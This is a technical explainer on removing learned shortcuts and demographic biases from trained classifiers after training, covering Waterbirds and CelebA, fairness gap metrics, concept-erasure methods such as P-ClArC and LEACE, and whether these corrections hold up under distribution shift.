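# Robustness of post-hoc shortcut and bias removal under distribution shift

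## What is a learned shortcut, and what can change at deployment?

Post-hoc shortcut removal corrects a trained machine-learning model so that its predictions rely less on shortcuts, also called spurious features. These are features that correlated with the right answer in the training data but have no bearing on the task, such as the background of a photograph when the task is to classify the bird in it, or a person's sex when the task is to judge hair colour. A feature that does bear on the task, like the bird's shape, is a core feature. Post-hoc corrections often raise accuracy or fairness on the data where their designers tried them, but it is harder to tell whether the improvement lasts once the inputs change.

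The same feature can be a shortcut for one task and a core feature for another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that for classifying birds by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the plumage the shortcut. It also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds spend their time near water, so that correlation will mostly hold wherever the model is deployed, but a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures can be missing from the next batch.

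### How training arrives at the background

Two image datasets recur in this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto land or water scenes from another. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

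They also used CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label and sex as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that 44% of the training images are non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. Unlike Waterbirds, CelebA is lopsided, because being a man is strong evidence against blond hair but being a woman is only weak evidence for it. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) notes that some of the hair labels are also wrong.

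Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training data, so each kind of image counts in proportion to how common it is. The 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1% of the weight, and a model that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in this way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds test images and 60.0% on the kind of image where it did worst. For CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

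On the training images, though, the same models were right almost every time, even on the exceptions. The bird's body determines the label in every picture, so it is odd that training did not produce models that rely on the body alone.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, answer with a toy problem in which each input has the form

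$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

Here $y$ is the label (+1 or −1), and it appears in the input as a perfect core feature. The shortcut $z$ agrees with $y$ in 90% of training examples, the factor $B$ makes its coordinate large, and $\delta$ is a long vector of random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such examples with $B = 10$ and 300 dimensions got every training example right, but fewer than 40% of test examples when the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

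The reason is that, of the many solutions that fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the max-margin one, which has the smallest weights that put every training example at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. Since $Bz$ is large, a small weight on it is enough to classify the 90% correctly. The other 10% are then misclassified, and the correction that needs the least additional weight is to use the noise peculiar to each of them. Combining the shortcut with memorised noise requires smaller weights overall than using the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the exceptions are few enough and both $B$ and the number of noise dimensions are large enough, and they see the same dependence when they train neural networks. This fits the Waterbirds results well, where accuracy is perfect on the 56 exceptions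 in training but poor on new ones.

A shortcut learned early can also keep a network from learning the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network trained on data whose label is the exclusive-or of two input coordinates, while a third coordinate agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns the third coordinate first, and exponentially fast. Once it correctly classifies the majority of examples, where that coordinate agrees with the label, by a wide margin, they contribute little gradient and the exclusive-or stays suppressed. As the dimension grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, even with enough data to learn the exclusive-or by itself.

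The proof assumes that the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence of a milder outcome, in which the network eventually learns the exclusive-or but keeps the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. Everything that follows depends on which outcome is closer to the truth for a given model, because a correction after training can only redirect the model to a core feature it has already learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) argues that more data can move a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex feature, but only when the better predictions justify the added complexity.

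### Groups and gaps

In this literature, a group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut or of a demographic attribute. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write it as the pair $g = (y, a)$. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are called bias-aligned because they follow the training correlation, and the other two groups are called bias-conflicting because they break it. These terms fit CelebA less well, since non-blond women formally break the correlation but are also the largest group. The shortcut instead lowers accuracy on blond men.

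Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst. If a model gets at least 80% in every group, its average accuracy stays at or above 80% however the proportions of those groups change, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. But worst-group accuracy can be high even when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is low. For example, if a CelebA model is right on 90% of blond men and 95% of other men, roughly seven in ten of the men it labels blond are not, because non-blond men outnumber blond men by about forty to one. In *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

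Fairness research cares about the difference between demographic groups, in an error rate or in the rate of favourable decisions. That difference is the fairness gap, and the choice of rate matters a good deal. Demographic parity asks that people get the favourable decision equally often whatever their attribute $A$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one demographic. They propose equalised odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

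$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same for every value of the protected attribute. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates, where $y = 1$, to match. For example, among people who would repay a loan, the same fraction must get one whatever their protected attribute. When groups are defined by both label and protected attribute, an equal-opportunity gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups that share the favourable label.

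These gaps behave differently when the population changes. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not, in both demographics. If half of each demographic would repay, the model approves 50% of each and every gap is zero. If the lender then uses the model in a town where 30% of one demographic and 50% of the other would repay, the approval rates become 34% and 50%. The demographic parity gap is now 16 points, but the equalised-odds gap is still zero because the model's error rates in each demographic have not changed.

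### What can change

The move to the new town is a subpopulation shift: the proportions of the groups change, while each group looks the same as before. Yang and colleagues write the training data as a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the deployment data as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, with the same group distributions $P_g$ and new weights. (Usage is not settled. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, keep "subpopulation shift" for a change in how common each label is, and treat a changed link between shortcut and label as a form of "mechanism shift".)

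In a covariate shift, the inputs change because of a new camera, hospital or prompt format, but the right answer for a given input stays the same. The group distributions $P_g$ now change too. A new photo of a waterbird on land still belongs to the same group, but its pixels are different, and so are the network's activations. Worst-group accuracy on the old groups is no longer a lower bound on average accuracy, because that bound held only for mixtures of those groups.

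A third possibility is that a shortcut learned in training starts to cause errors only at deployment. It may look new, but a model whose weights are fixed cannot learn new shortcuts. Suppose the photographer's signature accompanied every waterbird in both the training data and the data used to correct the model, so that neither contained an example where signature and label disagreed. A correction aimed at the background could leave the model's reliance on the signature intact, and the scores would not reveal this until the signature disappeared. Image benchmarks such as UrbanCars deliberately include two shortcuts for this reason.

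The closest setting in *Change is Hard* is "attribute generalization", where the test data contain attribute values that never occurred in training. Existing algorithms helped little in this setting. Without group labels, the best algorithm on Waterbirds beat standard training by about 20 points of worst-group accuracy (89.0% against 69.1%). On ImageNetBG, which tests unseen attributes, the best algorithm beat standard training by only 1.4 points (78.2% against 76.8%).

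### A balanced test is already a shift

An ordinary test set, split off at random from the training data, contains the same correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026) stress in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a model that relies on a shortcut therefore scores well throughout development. The Waterbirds validation and test sets avoid this by showing half of each kind of bird on each background. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the sets this way to get enough rare images for a stable estimate, and they weight the groups back to the training proportions when they report average accuracy.

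So the standard test of a correction is itself a subpopulation shift, in which the share of bias-aligned examples falls from 95% to 50%. *ExMap* (2024) explicitly calls it a distribution shift. Corrections are often tuned on a validation set with the same balance as the test set, which gives them information about the test distribution, as *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) observes. CelebA, by contrast, keeps its official split, and its test set has 180 blond men, according to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026). They make up about 0.9% of the test set, roughly the same share as in training, and are so few that a single image changes worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

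How much the mix matters is easy to see with made-up numbers. A model scores 95% on bias-aligned examples and 50% on bias-conflicting ones. After a correction it scores 90% and 80%. Its average accuracy depends on what share of the test examples is aligned:

| Share bias-aligned | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.75% | 89.5% |
| 86% (six in seven) | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 85% |

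The correction loses 3.25 points on a test set that resembles the training data and gains 12.5 on a balanced one. Both results are correct, so reporting only one can make the correction look either harmful or helpful. It breaks even when six in seven examples are aligned, so under subpopulation shift it helps only if the aligned share at deployment is below that.

But this arithmetic takes the four accuracies as fixed, and a covariate shift can change them. Suppose a new camera leaves the original model's accuracies at 95% and 50% but lowers the corrected model's to 85% and 55%, because the correction depended on details of the old images. On a balanced mix, the corrected model now averages 70%, below the original's 72.5%. A benchmark that only changes the proportions of its groups cannot detect this, because it doesn't include the covariate shift that deployment may add.

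Chest X-ray classification provides a real example of the second shift. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on chest X-rays from Stanford to recognise scans with no disease. A false positive here means telling an ill patient that nothing is wrong. The false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 points on Stanford's data. On X-rays from Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women.

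### What "without retraining" covers

Cost is one reason not to retrain a model that has learned a damaging shortcut, but often the people who find the problem can't retrain it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the usual obstacles, such as a vendor that retrains on its own schedule or an interface that returns predictions without showing how the model was built. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends post-processing for proprietary and legacy systems already in production for the same reasons. Vitry and colleagues consider an auditor who has a frozen model and some labelled images, but no training pipeline and usually no group labels.

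Post-hoc mitigation is any correction made after training that leaves all or nearly all of the learned weights unchanged. The methods differ in how deep in the model they intervene.

The shallowest methods change only the model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues apply a different decision threshold to a trained model's scores for each demographic group, choosing the thresholds (with some randomisation if needed) to satisfy equalised odds with the smallest loss of accuracy. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it does require data on scores, attributes and true outcomes to set the thresholds, and each person's attribute when the decision is made. The thresholds suit the population that supplied those data. Every method here depends in the same way on a fitting distribution, meaning the data used to estimate and tune the correction.

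Some methods edit activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They look for a concept direction, a vector in activation space along which examples with and without some attribute differ, and remove or weaken the component of each input's activations along it. Vitry and colleagues suppressed such concepts in frozen image classifiers and raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA without changing any weights. A blunter method disables whole neurons that seem to carry the shortcut by setting their activations to zero.

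Other methods make limited changes to the weights. Machine unlearning began as a way to remove the influence of particular training examples for privacy reasons, and *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies it to the examples from which the model learned a bias. Last-layer retraining keeps the whole feature extractor and refits only the final linear layer on a small balanced set. This is about as much as a method can change and still be called post-hoc, and it explicitly relies on the assumption from the training theory that the model already computes the core feature.

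The usual retraining baseline is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the network to minimise the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss. It needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues used it with strong regularisation and reached worst-group accuracies of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

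## How is a shortcut's direction removed from a trained model?

The $m$ activations at one layer of a network are the coordinates of a point in $m$-dimensional space. Adding a watermark to an image, or changing its background from land to water, tends to move this point in roughly the same direction whatever else the image shows. Activation editing relies on this regularity, so it needs an estimate of the direction and a rule for changing each image's position along it.

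### Finding the direction

One way to estimate the direction is to train a linear classifier. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, collect images with the shortcut and images without it, record their activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights form a concept activation vector. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its examiner's body language.)

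The weights that best separate two sets may not point the way the shortcut moves the activations, however. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, blame distractors, which are signals unrelated to the concept that still help a classifier separate the sets. A layer with only two activations is enough to show how this happens. Let $c$ be 1 if the image has a watermark and 0 if it doesn't, let $n$ be the image's brightness, which varies independently of the watermark, and let the activations be

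$$a = (c + n,\; n)$$

Adding a watermark moves the activations along $(1, 0)$. But the best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the brightness, so its weights are $(1, -1)$, 45 degrees from the watermark's direction. Removing the component along those weights turns the activations into $(c/2 + n,\; c/2 + n)$, so any later layer that uses the first number still receives half of the watermark.

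Pahde and colleagues propose a pattern-based vector, which reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the shortcut from the activations, it predicts each activation from the shortcut, and the slopes make up the vector. When the shortcut is either present or absent, each slope is simply the average activation with the shortcut minus the average without it:

$$v \propto \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

So for such a shortcut, the pattern-based vector and the difference of group means are the same. In the watermark example, both give the correct direction, $(1, 0)$.

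Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, compared a pattern-based vector with a classifier's weights as estimates of a shortcut's direction in a ResNet-18, a small image network. They added a green box to computer-generated pictures of birds and a light reflection to photographs of skin lesions. They then computed the cosine between each estimate and the actual change in activations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For the green box, the cosine was 0.82 for the pattern-based vector and 0.10 for the classifier's weights. For the reflection, it was 0.62 and 0.34.

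Those vectors came from pairs of images that were identical except for the added object, so the pattern-based vector was an average of the same kind of change it was scored against. When Bareeva and colleagues used ordinary images from the dataset instead, its scores fell to 0.56 and 0.47. A single direction is thus only an approximation to what a reflection does, even with ideal data. (RoboShot and PRISM, two methods for models trained jointly on images and text, take the direction from a written description of the shortcut instead.)

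### Why the examples come from one class

Anders and colleagues compute the difference of means within a single class. On Waterbirds, that would mean comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land and leaving out the landbirds. This ignores most of the data, but it keeps differences between the two kinds of bird out of the estimate of the background direction.

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. Changing a landbird into a waterbird moves the activations by $t$, and changing land into water moves them by $s$, where $t$ and $s$ have length 1 and are at right angles. If a landbird on land sits at zero, the average image with a water background sits at $s + 0.95t$ and the average image with a land background at $0.05t$. The difference is

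$$(s + 0.95t) - 0.05t = s + 0.9t$$

Nine-tenths of the class direction has slipped into the supposed background direction. Among waterbirds alone, the difference is exactly $s$.

Removing the mixed direction does more than weaken the class signal. Only one dimension of the plane spanned by $s$ and $t$ is left, and the four kinds of image lie along it as follows:

| Image | Position after removing $s + 0.9t$ |
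|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.07 |
| Landbird on land | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.74 |
| Landbird on water | −0.67 |

The two bias-aligned groups of birds, which used to be the easiest to classify, now have nearly the same position. The edit has reversed the background's effect on position instead of removing it, so water now makes a bird look less like a waterbird.

Using one class avoids this, but it assumes that the background moves the activations the same way in the other class. It also needs enough bias-conflicting examples for a stable average, and the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

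### Changing the position along it

Let $v$ be the estimated direction, scaled to length 1. The position of an activation vector $a$ along it is the number $v^\top a$, and the simplest edit subtracts that component:

$$a' = a - v\,(v^\top a)$$

This is a projection onto the space at right angles to $v$, which language model researchers call directional ablation. Every image ends up at zero along $v$, so the later layers can't use $v$ to tell images apart. But if clean images average 4 along $v$ and watermarked images average 10, the later layers may never have received an input near zero along $v$ during training.

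Anders and colleagues' method, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), moves every image to the average of the clean examples instead:

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - \mu^-)$$

In the example, the edit moves every image to 4 along $v$. The method assumes that the network encodes everything except the shortcut at right angles to $v$. If so, clean images are already close to 4, so the edit hardly changes them.

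When only a linear classifier with weights $w$ follows the edited layer, the edit is equivalent to replacing $w$ with $w - v(v^\top w)$ and shifting the decision threshold. The value that replaces the old position along $v$ affects only the threshold. Anders and colleagues point out that using the clean average as this value can leave the boundary too close to one class, and that using the average of all images in the class, watermarked or not, would correct this. Delzer and Bender included the method in their independent comparison of corrections partly because it requires little computation.

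Affine concept editing uses the midpoint between the two group averages, which would be 7 in the example. This suits attributes such as sex or race, where neither group is the "clean" one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, apply it to language models that make hiring decisions. At each layer, they average the activations over all tokens for the two demographic groups, take the difference, and divide each entry by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that activation. This keeps a few activations with very large values from dominating the direction. They scale the result to length 1 and call it $u$:

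$$u \propto \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u^\top \mu^+ + u^\top \mu^-\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The edit then sets every activation's position along $u$ to $b$:

$$a' = a - u\,(u^\top a - b)$$

For a given direction, this erases the same variation as plain projection and differs only in the constant it substitutes. That constant can still matter a great deal when nonlinear layers follow. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the position to zero damaged some models, such as Google's Gemma-3, so badly that they no longer gave valid answers.

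### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

A shortcut may be encoded in more than one direction, so a linear classifier can sometimes still detect it after one projection. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the shortcut, projects out the classifier's weights, and repeats both steps on what is left until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

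Each round also removes any other information encoded along those weights. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues used INLP to erase part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT, a language model (*LEACE*, 2023). After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions and left no part-of-speech information that a linear classifier could use.

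LEACE is based on a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which states that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the attribute. Equal averages are enough for the following reason. Suppose each example's score from a linear classifier is replaced with the average score of all examples that share its attribute value. For a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, this cannot increase the average loss. If the average activations are equal across groups, the average scores are too, so the replacement is a constant guess and the original classifier did no better.

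Many edits would equalise the averages. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the part that correlates with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this reduces to

$$a' = a - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta, \qquad \delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

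where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula brings together the two ways of finding a direction. The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ gives the weights of a standard linear classifier, which LEACE uses to measure how much of the shortcut an image contains. It then subtracts that amount along the difference of means.

In the watermark example, LEACE turns $(c + n,\, n)$ into $(\bar{c} + n,\, n)$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c$. This removes the watermark and keeps both copies of the brightness. Plain projection along $(1, 0)$ would give $(0, n)$, which removes the watermark but also the first copy of the brightness. Keeping that copy matters for later layers that are left unchanged. It gives no advantage if the final linear classifier is retrained on the edited activations, because both edits leave the classifier the same information.

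The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on CelebA with four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and erasing the other. It measured how well classifiers could still detect the erased attribute using AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above a random example without it (0.5 for guessing). A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new images. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. If the edit comes just before the final linear layer, that layer can't use the remaining nonlinear traces, but if the edit comes earlier, the layers in between might.

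Equal averages also do not imply equal error rates. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158.

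The most serious difficulty arises when the attribute correlates with the label, as shortcuts do by definition. LEACE as usually applied equalises the averages over all classes together, so it removes the mixed direction $s + 0.9t$ from the bird example. He and colleagues prove that every edit with this goal has the same problem. Let $\beta$ be the share of waterbirds among images with water minus their share among images with land, and let $d$ be the gap between the average scores that a linear classifier gives waterbirds and landbirds on the same background. If that gap is the same on both backgrounds, equal overall averages force the background to shift the score within each class by

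$$-\beta d$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ and $d = 0.74$, this gives the −0.67 in the table. The classifier must either lose its ability to separate the birds or penalise those on their usual background. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor, and the same objection applies here to the activations.

He and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from the representations of an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a pneumothorax. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax classifier from 0.907 to 0.731. Treated cases had been easier to detect than untreated ones, but became harder to detect after the removal.

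The remedy, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a pneumothorax. Fitting it requires both labels, but the finished edit applies the same formula to every image and needs no labels. The AUROC recovered to 0.865. The rarest combination, a tube without a pneumothorax, had only about 100 images for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions, so the edit may be imprecise on new patients. On CelebA, the method helped only for strongly correlated pairs of attributes, and most pairs correlate only weakly.

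### When the class and shortcut directions overlap

Even if the shortcut direction is estimated perfectly, projecting it out also removes part of the class direction unless the two are at right angles. Suppose the cosine between them is 0.6. A class direction of length 1 then has a component of length 0.6 along the shortcut and, by Pythagoras, a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$ at right angles to it. Projection removes the first component, which leaves 80% of the length. If the average waterbird and the average landbird were 10 units apart along the class direction, they are now 8 apart. With a cosine of 0.9, only 44% of the length would remain.

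Some of this overlap comes from estimating the direction on correlated data, and some exists in the network itself. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) addresses the overlap that comes from estimation. Its method trains two linear classifiers at once, one for the shortcut and one for the class, and forces their weights to be at right angles. It projects out the class weights and repeats until no class information is left, so that the shortcut direction it then records can't contain any. An outer loop repeats this process to find more shortcut directions. The method accepts a direction only if it predicts the shortcut better than always guessing the most common label would, and better than it predicts the class.

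Holstege and colleagues tested this on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They removed the shortcut from the last-layer activations of a ResNet-50, trained a new linear classifier on the result, and tested it on a set without the correlation. When 90% of the training birds were on their usual background, the accuracies were:

| Method | Bias-aligned groups | Bias-conflicting groups | Worst group |
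|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 72.4% |
| INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 61.1% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 87.8% |

(Every figure is an average over five runs, so the worst-group average can be lower than any single group's.)

INLP and LEACE reversed the bias, as the bird example predicts. The classifier became better on birds against unusual backgrounds and much worse on birds against ordinary ones. When the training data had no correlation between bird and background, all four methods reached about 87% on the worst group. The damage therefore comes from this correlation, which is also the reason a correction is needed.

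The worst-group accuracy of joint subspace estimation also fell on CelebA, from 80.9% without a correlation to 74.4% with a strong one. On a text dataset, the method did no better than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT had made the two concepts overlap in the network, which would violate the method's assumption that the concepts' directions are at right angles.

If the overlap is in the network, a better estimate won't help much, but the correction can leave alone the images that don't need it. This is the idea behind Bareeva and colleagues' reactive ClArC. It applies the P-ClArC edit only when a condition holds:

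$$a' = \begin{cases} a - v\,v^\top(a - \mu^-) & \text{if the condition holds} \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Removal can be limited to images where a separate detector finds the shortcut, where the model predicts a class linked to the shortcut, or where both are true. Limiting it by class makes sense when the same feature is a shortcut for one class and a core feature for another. For example, a network may recognise horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing the direction for stripes on every image would make zebras look like horses to the network.

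Bareeva and colleagues measured how much damage the unconditional edit does to clean images, which contain no shortcut. One test used generated birds with ten background objects that occurred in only one class during training. Another used skin-lesion photographs with plasters, pen marks and reflections. The reactive version in this table requires both conditions:

| Data and network | Original | P-ClArC | Reactive ClArC |
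|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% |
| Birds, VGG16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| Skin lesions, VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

These losses are much larger than we would expect from a class direction that is 20% shorter. The layers after the edit are unchanged, so moving a clean class that already lies far along $v$ to the common average can push it across the decision boundary. Bareeva and colleagues found this with the green box. They had added the box to a third of the training images of one class and relabelled those images as the other class. The resulting ResNet-18 correctly classified 98.8% of clean images but only 12.1% of images with the box. P-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the box to 100% but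 cut it to 40.1% on clean images, because clean images of the second class also lay far along the box's direction. When the edit was applied only if a detector found the box, accuracy was 97.0% on images with the box and 97.6% on clean ones.

Correcting images that contain the shortcut is harder than sparing clean ones. On images with the green box, every version of the correction left accuracy at or below the original 27.3% for VGG16 and 6.1% for EfficientNet-B0. A detector can also miss the shortcut. When Bareeva and colleagues put a reflection on every skin-lesion test image, P-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, but the detector-based version reached only 27.6%. The detector also has to be fitted, and it could miss the shortcut more often in images from a new camera.

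### Directional ablation on standard benchmarks

In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) tried the simplest combination, a difference of means within one class followed by plain projection, on vision transformers. These image networks carry a summary of the image through their layers in a "class token". For each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activations of an underrepresented group from those of an overrepresented group with the same label.

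They compared two ways to use the resulting vectors. Full ablation removes a separate direction at every layer and position. The "best single layer" version takes the one layer's vector that works best on validation data and removes that direction throughout the network. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the better choice of class for each version:

| Dataset | Standard training | Full ablation | Best single layer | Group DRO |
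|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.46% | 83.95% | 76.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 62.22% | 64.84% | 88.9% |
| UTKFace | 74.3% | 50.98% | 79.67% | 81.6% |

On Waterbirds, full ablation closed about three-quarters of the gap to group DRO, which retrains the network with group labels. Average accuracy also rose, from 89.43% to 92.49%. On CelebA, the better version closed about two-fifths of the gap but still misclassified more than a third of the worst group. The group DRO figures come from earlier work, so differences between the networks may explain part of the remaining gap.

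On Waterbirds, full ablation reached 83.95% with a direction from landbirds but 78.19% with one from waterbirds. This may be because the training set has roughly 180 landbirds on water, about three times the number of waterbirds on land, which makes the landbird average more reliable.

UTKFace is a collection of face photographs in which the label is gender and the shortcut is age. Full ablation lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to 50.98% or 47.11%, depending on which class supplied the vectors, while the single-layer version raised it to 79.67% or 76.50%. Age and gender may well affect many of the same facial features, in which case removing the age direction at every layer would repeatedly remove information about gender too. Gupta and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their results show that the version that works best on one dataset can be harmful on another.

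Gupta and colleagues computed the vectors on each dataset's training split, chose the layer on its validation split and measured accuracy on its test split. The Waterbirds gain therefore held under the subpopulation shift between the training split and the balanced test split, but the test images were made in the same way as the training images. They did not test the vectors on images from another source, and they list domain shift among the problems for future work.

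## What can be switched off, unlearned or refitted instead?

Most methods that remove a shortcut's direction need examples sorted by whether they contain the shortcut, which an auditor can't provide without knowing what the shortcut is. Vitry and colleagues look for the shortcut in the model's mistakes and need only class labels on a held-out set of images.

### Tracing the shortcut through errors

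Their method begins by splitting the activations into parts. For each class, it cuts the images that the model assigns to that class into patches and records each patch's activations just before the final classifier. No activation at this layer is negative, so non-negative matrix factorisation can approximate a patch's activations $a$ as a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors $w_k$:

$$a \approx \sum_k u_k w_k, \qquad u_k \geq 0$$

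With ten vectors per class on Waterbirds, at least one reliably responded mostly to background.

The next step is to identify that vector without background labels. Suppose the model takes a waterbird on land for a landbird. The waterbird's body is already in the picture, so the evidence the model lacks is probably water. A gradient step on the activations, with the weights fixed, lowers the loss $L$ on this image:

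$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

If the step gives the water vector a positive weight $u_k$ where it had none, the model treats water as evidence for a waterbird. For a landbird that the model mistakes for a waterbird, the step should instead reduce that weight to zero. A vector's bias score averages the share of missed waterbirds in which the step switches the vector on and the share of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds in which the step switches it off, after subtracting from each the share in which the reverse happens. Vitry and colleagues treat any vector that scores above 0.55 as a shortcut. For every new image, they subtract those vectors' contributions and rescale the remainder to the original length.

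As a control, they also removed the same number of vectors at random. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Original model | Shortcut vectors removed | Random vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The gains are real but start from a low base. The corrected Waterbirds model, a ResNet-18, scores only a little above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues' larger ResNet-50 reached without correction. On CelebA, it isn't clear that the method removed information about sex. The vectors it picked out responded to hair length, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds, and none correlated strongly with the sex label. Unlike water, which a small patch can show directly, a person's sex shows up in a patch only through clues like these.

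Vitry and colleagues varied the audit data on a simpler task, Colored MNIST, where 95% of the training images of each handwritten digit have that digit's own colour. The original model's worst-group accuracy was 31.2%. The correction lowered it to 23.0% when the audit images had the same colours as the training images, to 15.0% when colour and digit were unrelated, and to 30.4% when each digit had a different colour than in training. Removing random vectors was worse in each case, so the method had found something related to colour. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and digit shape overlap so much in this network that removing one damages the other.

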